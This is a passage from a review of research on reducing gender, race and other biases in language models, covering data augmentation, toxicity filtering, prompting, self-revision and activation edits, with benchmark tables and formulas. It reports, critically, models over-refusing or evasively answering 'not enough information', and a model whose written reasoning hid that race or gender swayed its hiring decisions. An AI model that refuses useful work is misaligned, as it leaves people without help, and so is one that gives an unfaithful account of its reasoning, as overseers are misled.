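| el ingeniero bueno (masculine) | −27.63 | −27.80 | −28.50 |
| la ingeniera buena (feminine) | −31.34 | −31.65 | −30.46 |
| el ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.22 | −27.06 | −33.49 |

If these are natural logarithms, the masculine phrase was originally about 41 times as probable as the feminine one, but only 7 times as probable after the full method. The naive swap didn't reduce the difference, and it made the ungrammatical phrase more probable than either correct one.

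The paper reports that its method does not sacrifice grammar, but later makes an exception for Hebrew. Its evaluation also used short phrases rather than perplexity, so the effect on the models' overall quality is unclear.

Translation systems need each gender-swapped sentence in both languages. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) describes a simple solution of swapping the English sentence and having an existing system translate it. This could copy that system's gender mistakes into the new training data.

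### Filtering out toxic text

Engineers can also remove text before training instead of adding it. Most filters target toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, not stereotypes. "The nurse said she was late" fits a gender stereotype but should pass any toxicity filter. Experiments with these filters are therefore only indirect evidence about gender stereotypes, but they show what a model can lose when text is removed.

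In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, a collection of web pages, after removing documents that scored above a toxicity threshold on an automatic classifier. The table's second column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic. The other columns give the loss in nats per token.

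| Documents kept | Chance of toxic output | Loss: least toxic text | Loss: most toxic text | Loss: Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 85% | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 57% | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 22% | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

The model trained with the strictest filter performed about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. Some of this decline may come from training on much less text. But even the mildest filter raised the loss by 0.54 nats on toxic text and by only 0.03 on the least toxic text, so the damage was greatest on the kind of text that the filter removed.

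Not all of that text was abusive, because toxicity classifiers also tend to flag African American English and words such as "gay". Without filtering, the model predicted text about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased the loss more for text about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The loss also increased more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans. Welbl and colleagues think a less biased classifier might avoid this trade-off.

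Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem when they changed GPT-2 after pretraining rather than changing its pretraining data. They either trained it further on non-toxic comments or steered it away from toxicity as it wrote. One steering method multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minorities. With another steering method, perplexity on African American English went from about 3 times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. They blame biased labels in the toxicity data, which can do harm whether engineers use them before or after training.

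In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) also changed the data, and tested how this affected general ability. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained them further on each task. Filtering out the most toxic 14% of C4 lowered question-answering performance by an average of 1.2%, and filtering out 39% lowered it by 2.7%. The filtered models also became worse at recognising toxic text.

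Longpre and colleagues suggest that the loss in question answering may be due to the smaller amount of text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a filter for quality removed 54% of the documents and still raised performance by 0.7%. The content of the missing text evidently matters too. (Filtering for quality also made the models produce more toxic text.)

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for adding toxic text to training data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. More 4chan text made the models more toxic by default, but it also made toxicity easier to detect in their internal vectors. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none.

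Li and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a model trained on few examples of a concept represents it along a direction that overlaps with those of other concepts, so editing one disturbs the others. They tested only toxicity, but if this also applies to stereotypes, filtering them out of the training text could make later edits more damaging.

### Choosing the pretraining text

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that stereotype scores in OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining. The scores then changed little, even in the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The model tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when the words in it occurred together more often in the training text. Both findings support balancing the text before training begins.

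They then compared 25 one-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on a different mixture of text. Nobody had designed the mixtures to reduce bias, and the results followed no simple pattern. Leaving out Reddit moved gender scores closer to the ideal of 50 on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

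Differences of this size could be due to chance. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting points, overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence suggests that stereotypes form at that stage, but it doesn't show that any practical change to the data would prevent them.

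### More training for a finished model

Pretraining takes a lot of computation. Each of Welbl and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 processor cores, and they were small by current standards. CDA also makes the training text longer, which adds to the computation. Giving a finished model some extra training on altered text takes much less, but it loses the main advantage of changing the data, because the model has already learned from the unbalanced version.

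CDA has a mixed record when used this way. In the survey by Meade and colleagues, it worsened GPT-2's text prediction but not BERT's. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* attributes such losses to swapped sentences that are too simple or too unlike the original training data. Its method uses a large language model to add realistic context, then discards the sentences for which the smaller model's predictions are most uncertain.

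*Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested CDA and other methods on GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B. An "alignment tax" is the ability a model loses when engineers make it safer or fairer. On a broad knowledge test, CDA lowered Phi-2's score from 24.6% to about 23% and barely changed the other two models' scores. CDA for race also cut Llama 2's truthfulness score, as judged by another language model, from 80 to 40.

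They say their results confirm Meade and colleagues' finding that debiasing tends to reduce language-modelling quality. But the main correlation they report, −0.549, is between a model's size and how often debiasing made it worse. It is an average of three correlations, each based on only three models, and the middle-sized model did worst. This is too little evidence to show that debiasing harms larger models less often.

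Their own method trains a model to summarise Reddit posts, using good and bad examples. The good ones are human summaries and paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back. The bad ones include toxic rewrites and summaries with the wrong names or numbers. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

where the second term is small when the model's internal vectors for good summaries are close to one another and far from those for bad ones. They set $\alpha$ to 4. The table shows the toxicity of the summaries (lower is better) and their faithfulness to the original post (higher is better), both on a scale from 0 to 1.

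| Model | Treatment | Toxicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 0.048 | 0.118 |
| | CDA (gender) | 0.007 | 0.061 |
| | Contrastive | 0.041 | 0.136 |
| Phi-2 | None | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| | CDA (gender) | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| | Contrastive | 0.053 | 0.239 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| | CDA (gender) | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| | Contrastive | 0.068 | 0.325 |

Korkmaz and colleagues describe this as the first method to improve both measures consistently. It improved both in all three models, but the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that it reduces bias while improving factual accuracy. The experiment measured toxicity, not stereotypes, and faithfulness to a Reddit post is only one kind of accuracy.

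The comparison also favours the new method, because the unmodified models were not trained to write these summaries. That training alone might explain much of the large gain in faithfulness for Phi-2 and Llama 2. It probably doesn't explain the gain for GPT-2, since reducing $\alpha$ to 1 lowered faithfulness to 0.086, below the unmodified model's score.

CDA reduced toxicity far more, but not always by producing better summaries. For example, the CDA versions of Phi-2 generated no text for one abusive post about milk.

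## Does changing the model's behaviour work better?

Changing a model's behaviour can reduce bias in its answers with little loss of ability, but results depend heavily on the method. One approach from 2026 cut the average bias of a 27-billion-parameter model from 7.8 points to 1.7, and the model still answered about 90% of reasoning questions correctly. But when researchers asked four models to correct their own biases, all four became less accurate, mostly on tests of fairness. Anti-bias instructions that worked in simple tests failed in realistic hiring decisions. Editing the models' internal activations worked better in those decisions, and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

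### Training, prompting and run-time edits

Engineers can train a finished model to respond differently. Instruction training teaches the model from examples of good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Both methods can use LoRA, so the existing weights, including the embeddings, can stay unchanged.

Prompting changes only the model's input. A prompt can include an instruction to ignore race and gender, or an example of a fair answer. In self-revision, the model writes an answer, then gets it back with a request to remove any bias. The system in *Debias RAG* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) retrieves stereotyped statements related to the user's question, swaps the gendered and other sensitive words, and adds the rewritten statements to the prompt. This resembles counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), but it happens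 when the user asks a question rather than during training.

A run-time edit changes the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute and pass on, but not its weights. SentenceDebias and INLP worked this way in the survey of GPT-2 and BERT. Newer run-time edits differ mainly in which activations they change and by how much.

### BBQ and the problem of over-correction

A model that refuses to say anything about women or men will express few stereotypes, but it will also be of little use. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, can reveal this problem because it asks questions both with and without enough context to answer them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) says BBQ is commonly included in the company's model cards, the reports that accompany its models.

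In one BBQ question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The right answer is "not enough information", and a model that relies on stereotypes will tend to fail on questions like this. Other questions add a sentence that gives the answer, and a model that has become too cautious will fail on these by still choosing "not enough information".

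The usual bias score considers only the answers that name someone:

$$s = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1$$

The score $s$ is 1 if all the answers that name a person fit the stereotype, −1 if they all go against it, and 0 if they are evenly split. For questions without enough context, the final score is $s$ times the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "not enough information" to 90 of 100 such questions, names the stereotyped person 8 times and names the other person twice. Then $s$ is 0.6, and the final score is 0.06.

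This bias score can't detect over-correction by itself, so researchers also have to report accuracy. A model that always answers "not enough information" never names anyone, so it shows no bias on either kind of question, even though its answer is wrong whenever the question gives enough context.

### Teaching models to revise their answers

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, including imagining someone who contradicts the stereotype and looking for facts about the individual. It turns each technique into a three-step instruction, such as "recognize, imagine, reinforce".

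The researchers put these instructions in a prompt, trained models on 500 examples of them (plus 100 general ones), or had models use them to revise their first answers. They also combined training with the other two methods. The table shows the average distance from an unbiased score, calculated from their results on five tests: CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, BBQ and two coreference tests. A lower number means less bias.

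| Model | No change | Training | Revision | Training and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.3 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Nearly all of the reduction in bias came from revision. Training alone had little effect, and in the largest model it slightly increased bias. The models largely kept their ability, at least on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. After training alone, they averaged 76%, 90% and 92% on three such tests, in the order of the table. Raj and colleagues report that revision also preserved reasoning, and that the best combination was a mean bias of 2% with 90% accuracy. The main drawback was that revision took twice as long as a single answer.

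With one worked example added to the prompt, all three models scored exactly 0 on both halves of BBQ, the ideal score. The most likely explanation is that they always answered "not enough information". Their accuracy on the questions with enough context would show whether they did. The added example also moved the CrowS-Pairs score of Llama-3.1-8B from 65 to 21, much further from the ideal of 50.

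Over-correction is easier to see when a model writes freely. Raj and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete 50 sentences about different groups, and another language model scored the completions. On a scale from 0 to 2, refusals and evasions rose from 0.10 to 1.94 with training and revision combined, while respectful, specific content fell from 1.66 to 0.14. The harm score, out of 6, fell from 0.96 to 0.10, mostly because the model had stopped completing the sentences. With revision alone, the model refused much less than with both, and harm fell only to 0.76.

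In a larger writing test with 6,000 completions, a debiasing prompt cut the share that portrayed people negatively from 10.7% to 5.6%. Neutral completions also fell, from 41% to 13%, while positive ones rose from 46% to 74%. For example, the model completed a sentence about how a Black person earned money with "being an accomplished scientist and a successful entrepreneur". Praising everyone is kinder than stereotyping them, but it isn't necessarily neutral. Revision did not detectably reduce negative portrayals overall, and in sentences about occupations it raised them from 0.5% to 7.5%.

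### Training a model to correct itself

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can reach a stereotyped conclusion through those steps. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced several models to begin with a biased step, such as the claim that a chief executive must be dominant. (Its method shares only its name with the one Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021.) In 12% to 33% of cases, the models then wrote a word like "wait" or "but", which suggests that they had detected a problem. They usually reached the biased conclusion anyway.

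Feng and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B to recover from such steps. Let $c$ be the question plus the reasoning up to the biased step, $y^-$ the biased continuation and $y^+$ a corrected one. Training tries to increase

$$r = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid c)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid c)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ is a constant. The margin $r$ grows when the corrected continuation gains more probability than the biased one. Ordinary preference training compares whole answers, so it can also penalise sound reasoning that came before the mistake. This version compares only what follows. A further term in the objective discourages the model from making large gains on easy examples while neglecting hard ones.

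The next table shows accuracy before and after each model was asked to correct its own answers. ARC-C is a science test and GSM8K is a mathematics test. The last column averages these two with six fairness tests.

| Model | BBQ | ARC-C | GSM8K | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.2 → 89.0 | 83.8 → 81.9 | 85.1 → 84.8 | 70.4 → 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6 → 63.7 | 88.9 → 85.0 | 84.6 → 83.5 | 77.4 → 70.9 |
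| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 → 50.2 | 78.6 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 67.2 | 52.3 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 → 91.0 | 83.7 → 81.7 | 87.2 → 84.4 | 77.5 → 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after Self-Debias | 97.0 → 97.1 | 93.1 → 93.0 | 87.6 → 89.5 | 81.7 → 82.1 |

Without the special training, every model did worse after self-correction. About 90% of the original Qwen3-8B's loss came from three of the fairness tests, in which the model predicts things such as income, credit risk and whether a comment is toxic. Its science and mathematics scores fell by only two or three points each.

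These losses seem to contradict Raj and colleagues, who found that revision helped the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. However, the two studies used different instructions and different measures. A model that answers "not enough information" more often will have a lower bias score and may also have lower accuracy. After self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B got 50.2% of BBQ questions right. If half the questions lack enough context, a model that always answered "not enough information" would score about the same. Both teams may have observed the same over-correction, which lowered the bias score in one study and accuracy in the other.

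Self-Debias avoided this problem and did not reduce ability, but the averages overstate its advantage. Its training used BBQ questions, so its BBQ score is a weak test of whether it works elsewhere. Nearly 30% of its gain over the original Qwen3-8B came from ARC-C, which does not measure bias. Training on thousands of multiple-choice questions with written explanations may simply have made the model better at such tests. Self-correction itself added only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues also report success with Llama-3.1-8B, but three of its four averages are identical to those for Qwen3-8B, so the figures may contain a copying error.

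### Strengthening knowledge of bias

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) introduces KnowBias, a method that strengthens the neurons that seem to help a model recognise bias. Most debiasing methods try to suppress something instead. KnowBias assumes that a model can recognise bias even when it gives biased answers.

The method begins with simple questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, for which the expected answer is "no". For each neuron with normal activation $\bar h$, it calculates

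$$\text{Attr}(h) = \bar h \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(a^*\mid \gamma \bar h)}{\partial h}\,d\gamma$$

where $P(a^*)$ is the probability of the expected answer. In effect, this turns the neuron up gradually from zero to its normal level and adds up how much each small step changes that probability. Neurons with high scores on enough questions are selected, and the method multiplies their activations by a constant, $\lambda$, whenever the model runs. As few as 45 questions were enough to find a useful set.

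Pan and colleagues compared KnowBias with seven other methods on bias and on four tests of science and common sense. The table shows average ranks for bias (1 is best, 8 is worst) and average scores on the four tests. FairSteer is another run-time edit, and the debiasing prompt works in two stages.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: bias rank | Llama-3.2-3B: ability | Qwen-3-4B: bias rank | Qwen-3-4B: ability | Llama-3.1-8B: bias rank | Llama-3.1-8B: ability |
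|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.5% | | 87.0% | | 66.6% |
| FairSteer | 5.7 | 59.4% | 5.7 | 86.8% | 6.4 | 66.9% |
| Debiasing prompt | 3.3 | 49.9% | 4.3 | 74.4% | 4.0 | 55.0% |
| KnowBias | 1.8 | 60.0% | 2.1 | 84.6% | 2.3 | 63.7% |

KnowBias had the best bias rank on all three models and did far less harm than the prompt, but it still lowered ability by 2.5 points on Qwen-3-4B and 2.9 on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's table marks a score as seriously reduced if it fell by at least 5% of its original value. None of KnowBias's 12 scores has this mark, but four fell by between 4.8% and 5%.

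The evidence on bias also has problems. For BBQ questions with enough context, the paper gives the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B a gender bias score of −0.91. By the usual formula, more than 95% of the model's answers that name someone would have to go against the stereotype. A reasonably accurate model could not do this, because the correct answer often fits the stereotype. Raj and colleagues measured 0.03 for the same model across all types of bias. The two teams share several members, but they must have calculated the score differently.

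One of the paper's examples also shows a risk of aiming for equal probabilities. In a StereoSet question about an Eritrean man, the original model gave an 84% probability to his taking food to a homeless shelter and 11% to his looking for a car to steal. After KnowBias, both were at about 50%. By StereoSet's standard this is an improvement, but the criminal stereotype had become more than four times as probable.

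### Reducing one bias can increase another

Studies that target gender bias often measure only gender bias. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each of their 160 experiments targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four, for a total of 640 measurements.

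The researchers used StereoSet's combined score, which is higher when a model is both fair and able to tell sense from nonsense. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements, or about 150 of 480. For example, when the researchers targeted race, the combined score for professions fell by 3.2 points on average.

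The four methods differed in how often they reduced the targeted stereotype score:

| Method | Share of experiments with a lower stereotype score |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit (changes some weights) | 72.5% |
| Anti-bias prompt | 45.0% |
| Removing a direction from the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Removing a direction from one layer | 35.0% |

A method that only added random noise would lower the score about half the time, so three of these methods did no better than chance. This isn't surprising for the prompt because, judging by their names, only three of the ten models had been trained to follow instructions. The two methods that remove a direction are closely related to hard debiasing, so the results are evidence against simple run-time edits as well as prompts.

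Chand and colleagues think that models represent gender, race, religion and professions in overlapping ways, so a change to one disturbs the others. This is plausible, but the test was small. The largest changes appeared in religion, which had only 78 examples, so each one was worth 1.3 points. Other studies found that targeting one bias can also reduce others. Raj and colleagues report that teaching a model their techniques with examples about gender reduced other biases by up to 14.8%. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, using neurons found with questions about race reduced gender bias slightly more than using neurons found with questions about gender.

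Improvements can also be smaller on benchmarks that weren't used for tuning. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned run-time edits on BBQ, and these improved BBQ scores by 12.8% on average but StereoSet scores by only 1%.

### When fair-looking models make hiring decisions

*Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models could pass explicit bias tests and still show biased associations between words.

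Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether fair behaviour in a simple setting would carry over to a more realistic one. They gave models real CVs from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

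In the simple version, the instructions worked, and the gap between Black and white candidates was about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added the name of a company, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

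Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed the bias.

For four open models, Karvonen and Marks also tried a run-time edit. They found a race direction and a gender direction in each layer by comparing average activations for the two groups in a separate set of artificial examples. They divided each number in this difference by its standard deviation, so that numbers with a wide spread would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. If $u_d$ is the direction for attribute $d$, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit changes each activation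 vector $v$ to

$$v' = v - \sum_{d \in \{\text{race, gender}\}} \bigl(v\cdot u_d - b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

This edit moves the activation to the midpoint along each direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying it to every token in every layer reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in all the tests, and usually to less than 1.

The edit also worked when the CV gave no name but listed membership of an alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had found the race direction without using any colleges, so the edit evidently affected something more general than names.

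The effect on ability varied by model. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| MMLU score | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma-2 27B | Gemma-3 27B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 79.9% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| With the edit | 79.8% | 75.2% | 76.2% | 69.5% |
| Points lost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

The loss was tiny in the first two models. In Gemma-3 12B, it was almost as large as the difference between that model and the unedited 27B version, so the edit can still cause a substantial loss. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

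This is the strongest evidence for internal editing, because the researchers fitted the edit to one kind of text and tested it on another, and the edit worked where prompts had failed. But the experiment covers only two races and two genders, and the tests generally left out detailed job descriptions. The models also kept their anti-bias instructions throughout, so the experiment does not show how well the edit works without them.

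### How far can an edit go before ability falls?

Anthropic's study of feature steering varied the strength of a run-time edit to find where the damage began. It used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 29 features, which are directions in the model's activations that seem to correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "gender bias awareness". Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations:

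$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha f$$

The researchers tried values of the steering factor $\alpha$ from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU and on a test of medical research questions changed relatively little. Outside that range, accuracy fell steeply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The same range held for all 29 features. The post shows the MMLU results in a graph but gives no exact scores.

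Steering within the safe range could reduce bias. Steering a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" by a factor of 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, with reductions of 17% for age and 7% for disability, while accuracy on BBQ stayed steady. Steering a feature for neutrality reduced bias in all nine categories, with perhaps a slight loss of accuracy.

Features did not always have the effects their names suggested. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Anthropic chose the features by the kind of text that activates them, and a feature that activates on discussions of bias does not necessarily make a model less biased. In a small comparison on political questions, prompting had similar side effects to steering.

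Other models may have a narrower safe range. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones. Its scores on factual recall and reasoning fell, even though it never refused a question in those tests.

### Why a run-time edit may cost less

Karvonen and Marks's edit is much like the one that ruined Lu and colleagues' recurrent network. Both changed what a trained model computes without retraining its other weights. But Karvonen and Marks's edit lowered scores on a knowledge test by at most a few points.

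The size of the change is probably the main reason. Suppose that along the gender direction, the average activation is 50 for text about men and 52 for text about women. Deleting the direction, as older methods do, sets both to 0, a change of about 51. Moving them to the midpoint changes each by only 1 and still removes the difference between the averages. It also gives later layers a value close to those they received in training. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks found that setting the directions to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Gemma-3 has unusually large activations, which may explain the failure.

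The midpoint edit also avoids the equalising and rescaling steps of hard debiasing, which may have caused much of the damage to Lu and colleagues' network.

A run-time edit can also be limited to the task that needs it. An employer could turn it on for sorting CVs and off for translation, where the model has to get people's gender right. An edited embedding table affects everything the model reads or writes, unless the engineers also keep an unedited copy.

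The apparently smaller loss may be partly due to the choice of test. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model could lose little on it while getting much worse at writing, just as GPT-2's GLUE scores held steady after SentenceDebias while its writing got worse. Shan and Mueller's run-time edit to Gemma-2-9B raised perplexity sharply when it set the features tied to gender and professions to zero. Measuring perplexity after a shift to the midpoint would show how much of that damage the gentler edit avoids.

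## Should the associations be removed at all?

Whether to remove the associations depends mainly on who will use the vectors and for what. The best argument for keeping them is that prejudice lies in what a system does, so engineers should correct its decisions and leave its knowledge intact. This argument would hold even if editing the vectors did not harm model quality. But correcting decisions offers no protection when people reuse the vectors without adding a safeguard, or when a search engine ranks pages by similarity alone.

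### The case for leaving the vectors alone

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued against debiasing in the same 2016 paper that introduced the WEAT. They explain that "bias" in machine learning can mean any prior information, and that no system can act intelligently without some. They use "prejudice" for harmful biases. For example, GloVe vectors place flowers nearer than insects to pleasant words, and European American names nearer to those words than African American names. Only the pattern in the names is a prejudice, and it differs from the other pattern only in its consequences. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can remove prejudice by itself, and that engineers have to compensate for it instead.

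The researchers expect any correction to run into several problems. Embeddings absorb the whole range of human associations, so a list of stereotypes to delete will always be incomplete. Ideas about prejudice also change over time and differ between cultures. For example, people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness, and the researchers found the same pattern in word vectors. They ask whether this is a prejudice, and who should decide whether to correct it. Finally, some inequalities are worth knowing about. A program that screens job applicants should not use occupational stereotypes, but one that uses old job advertisements to infer whether men or women did the work needs those associations.

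They think debiasing changes how a system perceives the world, when the problem is how it acts. They call this "fairness through blindness" and predict that it will reduce accuracy, that prejudice will return through proxies, and that edited vectors will be hard to update as ideas of fairness change. They would rather have a system learn the associations along with explicit rules about when not to act on them, as people can.

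The comparison with people is not very reassuring. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people's implicit biases did not predict how well they cooperated. But they also describe an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 identical CVs, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. Their position is also inconsistent, because they suggest choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible, which would change a model's picture of the world too.

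Narayanan made the same case in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a 2016 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He proposed controlling prejudice in a separate component of an AI system. In the version of the paper published in *Science*, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan and colleagues no longer say that debiasing must reduce accuracy, and they describe their work as complementary to that of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Bryson (2016) later added to a blog post that the authors were "slightly mortified" by parts of the draft, so its strongest claims are a poor guide to their settled view.

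The *Science* paper keeps the central recommendation, calling for an explicit description of acceptable behaviour. In *Biased bots*, a Princeton University news release from the same month, Narayanan advised against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" the biases in language. He wanted machine learning to treat biases as part of the language and to have an explicit way of deciding which are acceptable.

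### Is bias part of what a word means?

The draft's most quoted claim is that "bias is meaning", which implies that removing bias removes meaning. Hal Daumé, a computer scientist, commented on CITP's post that he accepted that "doctor" correlates with "male" but did not see why that should be part of the word's meaning. Bryson replied that saying all bias is meaning might go too far, but that a word's meaning is exactly the expectations people have about its use.

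If meaning is defined this way, every edit changes meaning by definition, whether the lost association was useful, harmful or trivial. The claim therefore does not show how much worse a model will become. Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, objected to the definition itself. He argued that word vectors only summarise which words occur together, so closeness between vectors is not the same as meaning. Schmidt had a stake in the debate because he had published his own method for removing gender from word vectors the year before.

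The prediction about accuracy is different because experiments can test it, but the draft reported none. Later experiments found results ranging from a ruined language model to no measurable loss, and making "he" and "she" equally likely need only cause a tiny loss. So the draft was right that removing a predictive association must reduce accuracy somewhat, but this is a weak reason to avoid a careful edit. Of all the arguments against debiasing, this one depends most on the size of the measured loss.

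### Accurate facts and unfair guesses

The vectors reflect facts about first names as well as about employment. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested 50 names that both men and women use, such as Taylor and Kelly. Across these names, gender association correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with the name in the 1990 US census.

Correlations like this show that the vectors put jobs and names in roughly the right order, but not that every association is accurate. The link between African American names and unpleasant words, for instance, is not a fact about the people with those names. Bryson (2017) titled a post about the results *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True*.

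Even an accurate association can lead to unfair output. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time turned "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and the matching sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". When the researchers tried the 50 occupations from their employment test, the gender association of the word vectors almost perfectly predicted the pronoun. If 77% of programmers are men, the US figure that Princeton University gives, a translator that always picks the likelier pronoun will call 100% of them "he".

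Google Translate later addressed this problem without changing the association. It began to offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor", so the user could choose. This is an example of correcting a decision where it is made, and it works whatever the vectors contain.

Hard debiasing, by contrast, would remove the fact from the vectors in which the researchers found it. If the method equalised all the gendered pairs in the employment test, every occupation would score exactly zero, and the scores would no longer carry any information about employment. Word-similarity and analogy benchmarks would not detect this loss, and perplexity might barely change. The argument from useful knowledge can therefore hold even when these tests show no loss of quality, but it matters only if someone needs that knowledge from that particular model. A historian can use the original vectors, and an economist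 can look up the labour statistics.

### When identical treatment is a mistake

Much fairness research assumes that a fair model treats all groups alike. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rest on this assumption. They argue that it is often wrong. For example, the US military draft applies to men and not to women, and a model that denies this is mistaken.

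Descriptive questions have a factual answer, while the answer to a normative question depends on a stated value. One descriptive question concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear for its staff. US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so the shop may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap but must allow a hijab. One normative question describes two people in a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and asks which person it would be more harmful to guess had failed to understand the discussion. The stated value here is that a wrong guess does more harm when it fits a stereotype.

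A third kind of test measures only associations, such as the jobs a model names after "The woman worked as". Wang and colleagues consider these tests too vague to show whether a model is fair, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. Over half of the benchmarks they reviewed are tests of this kind.

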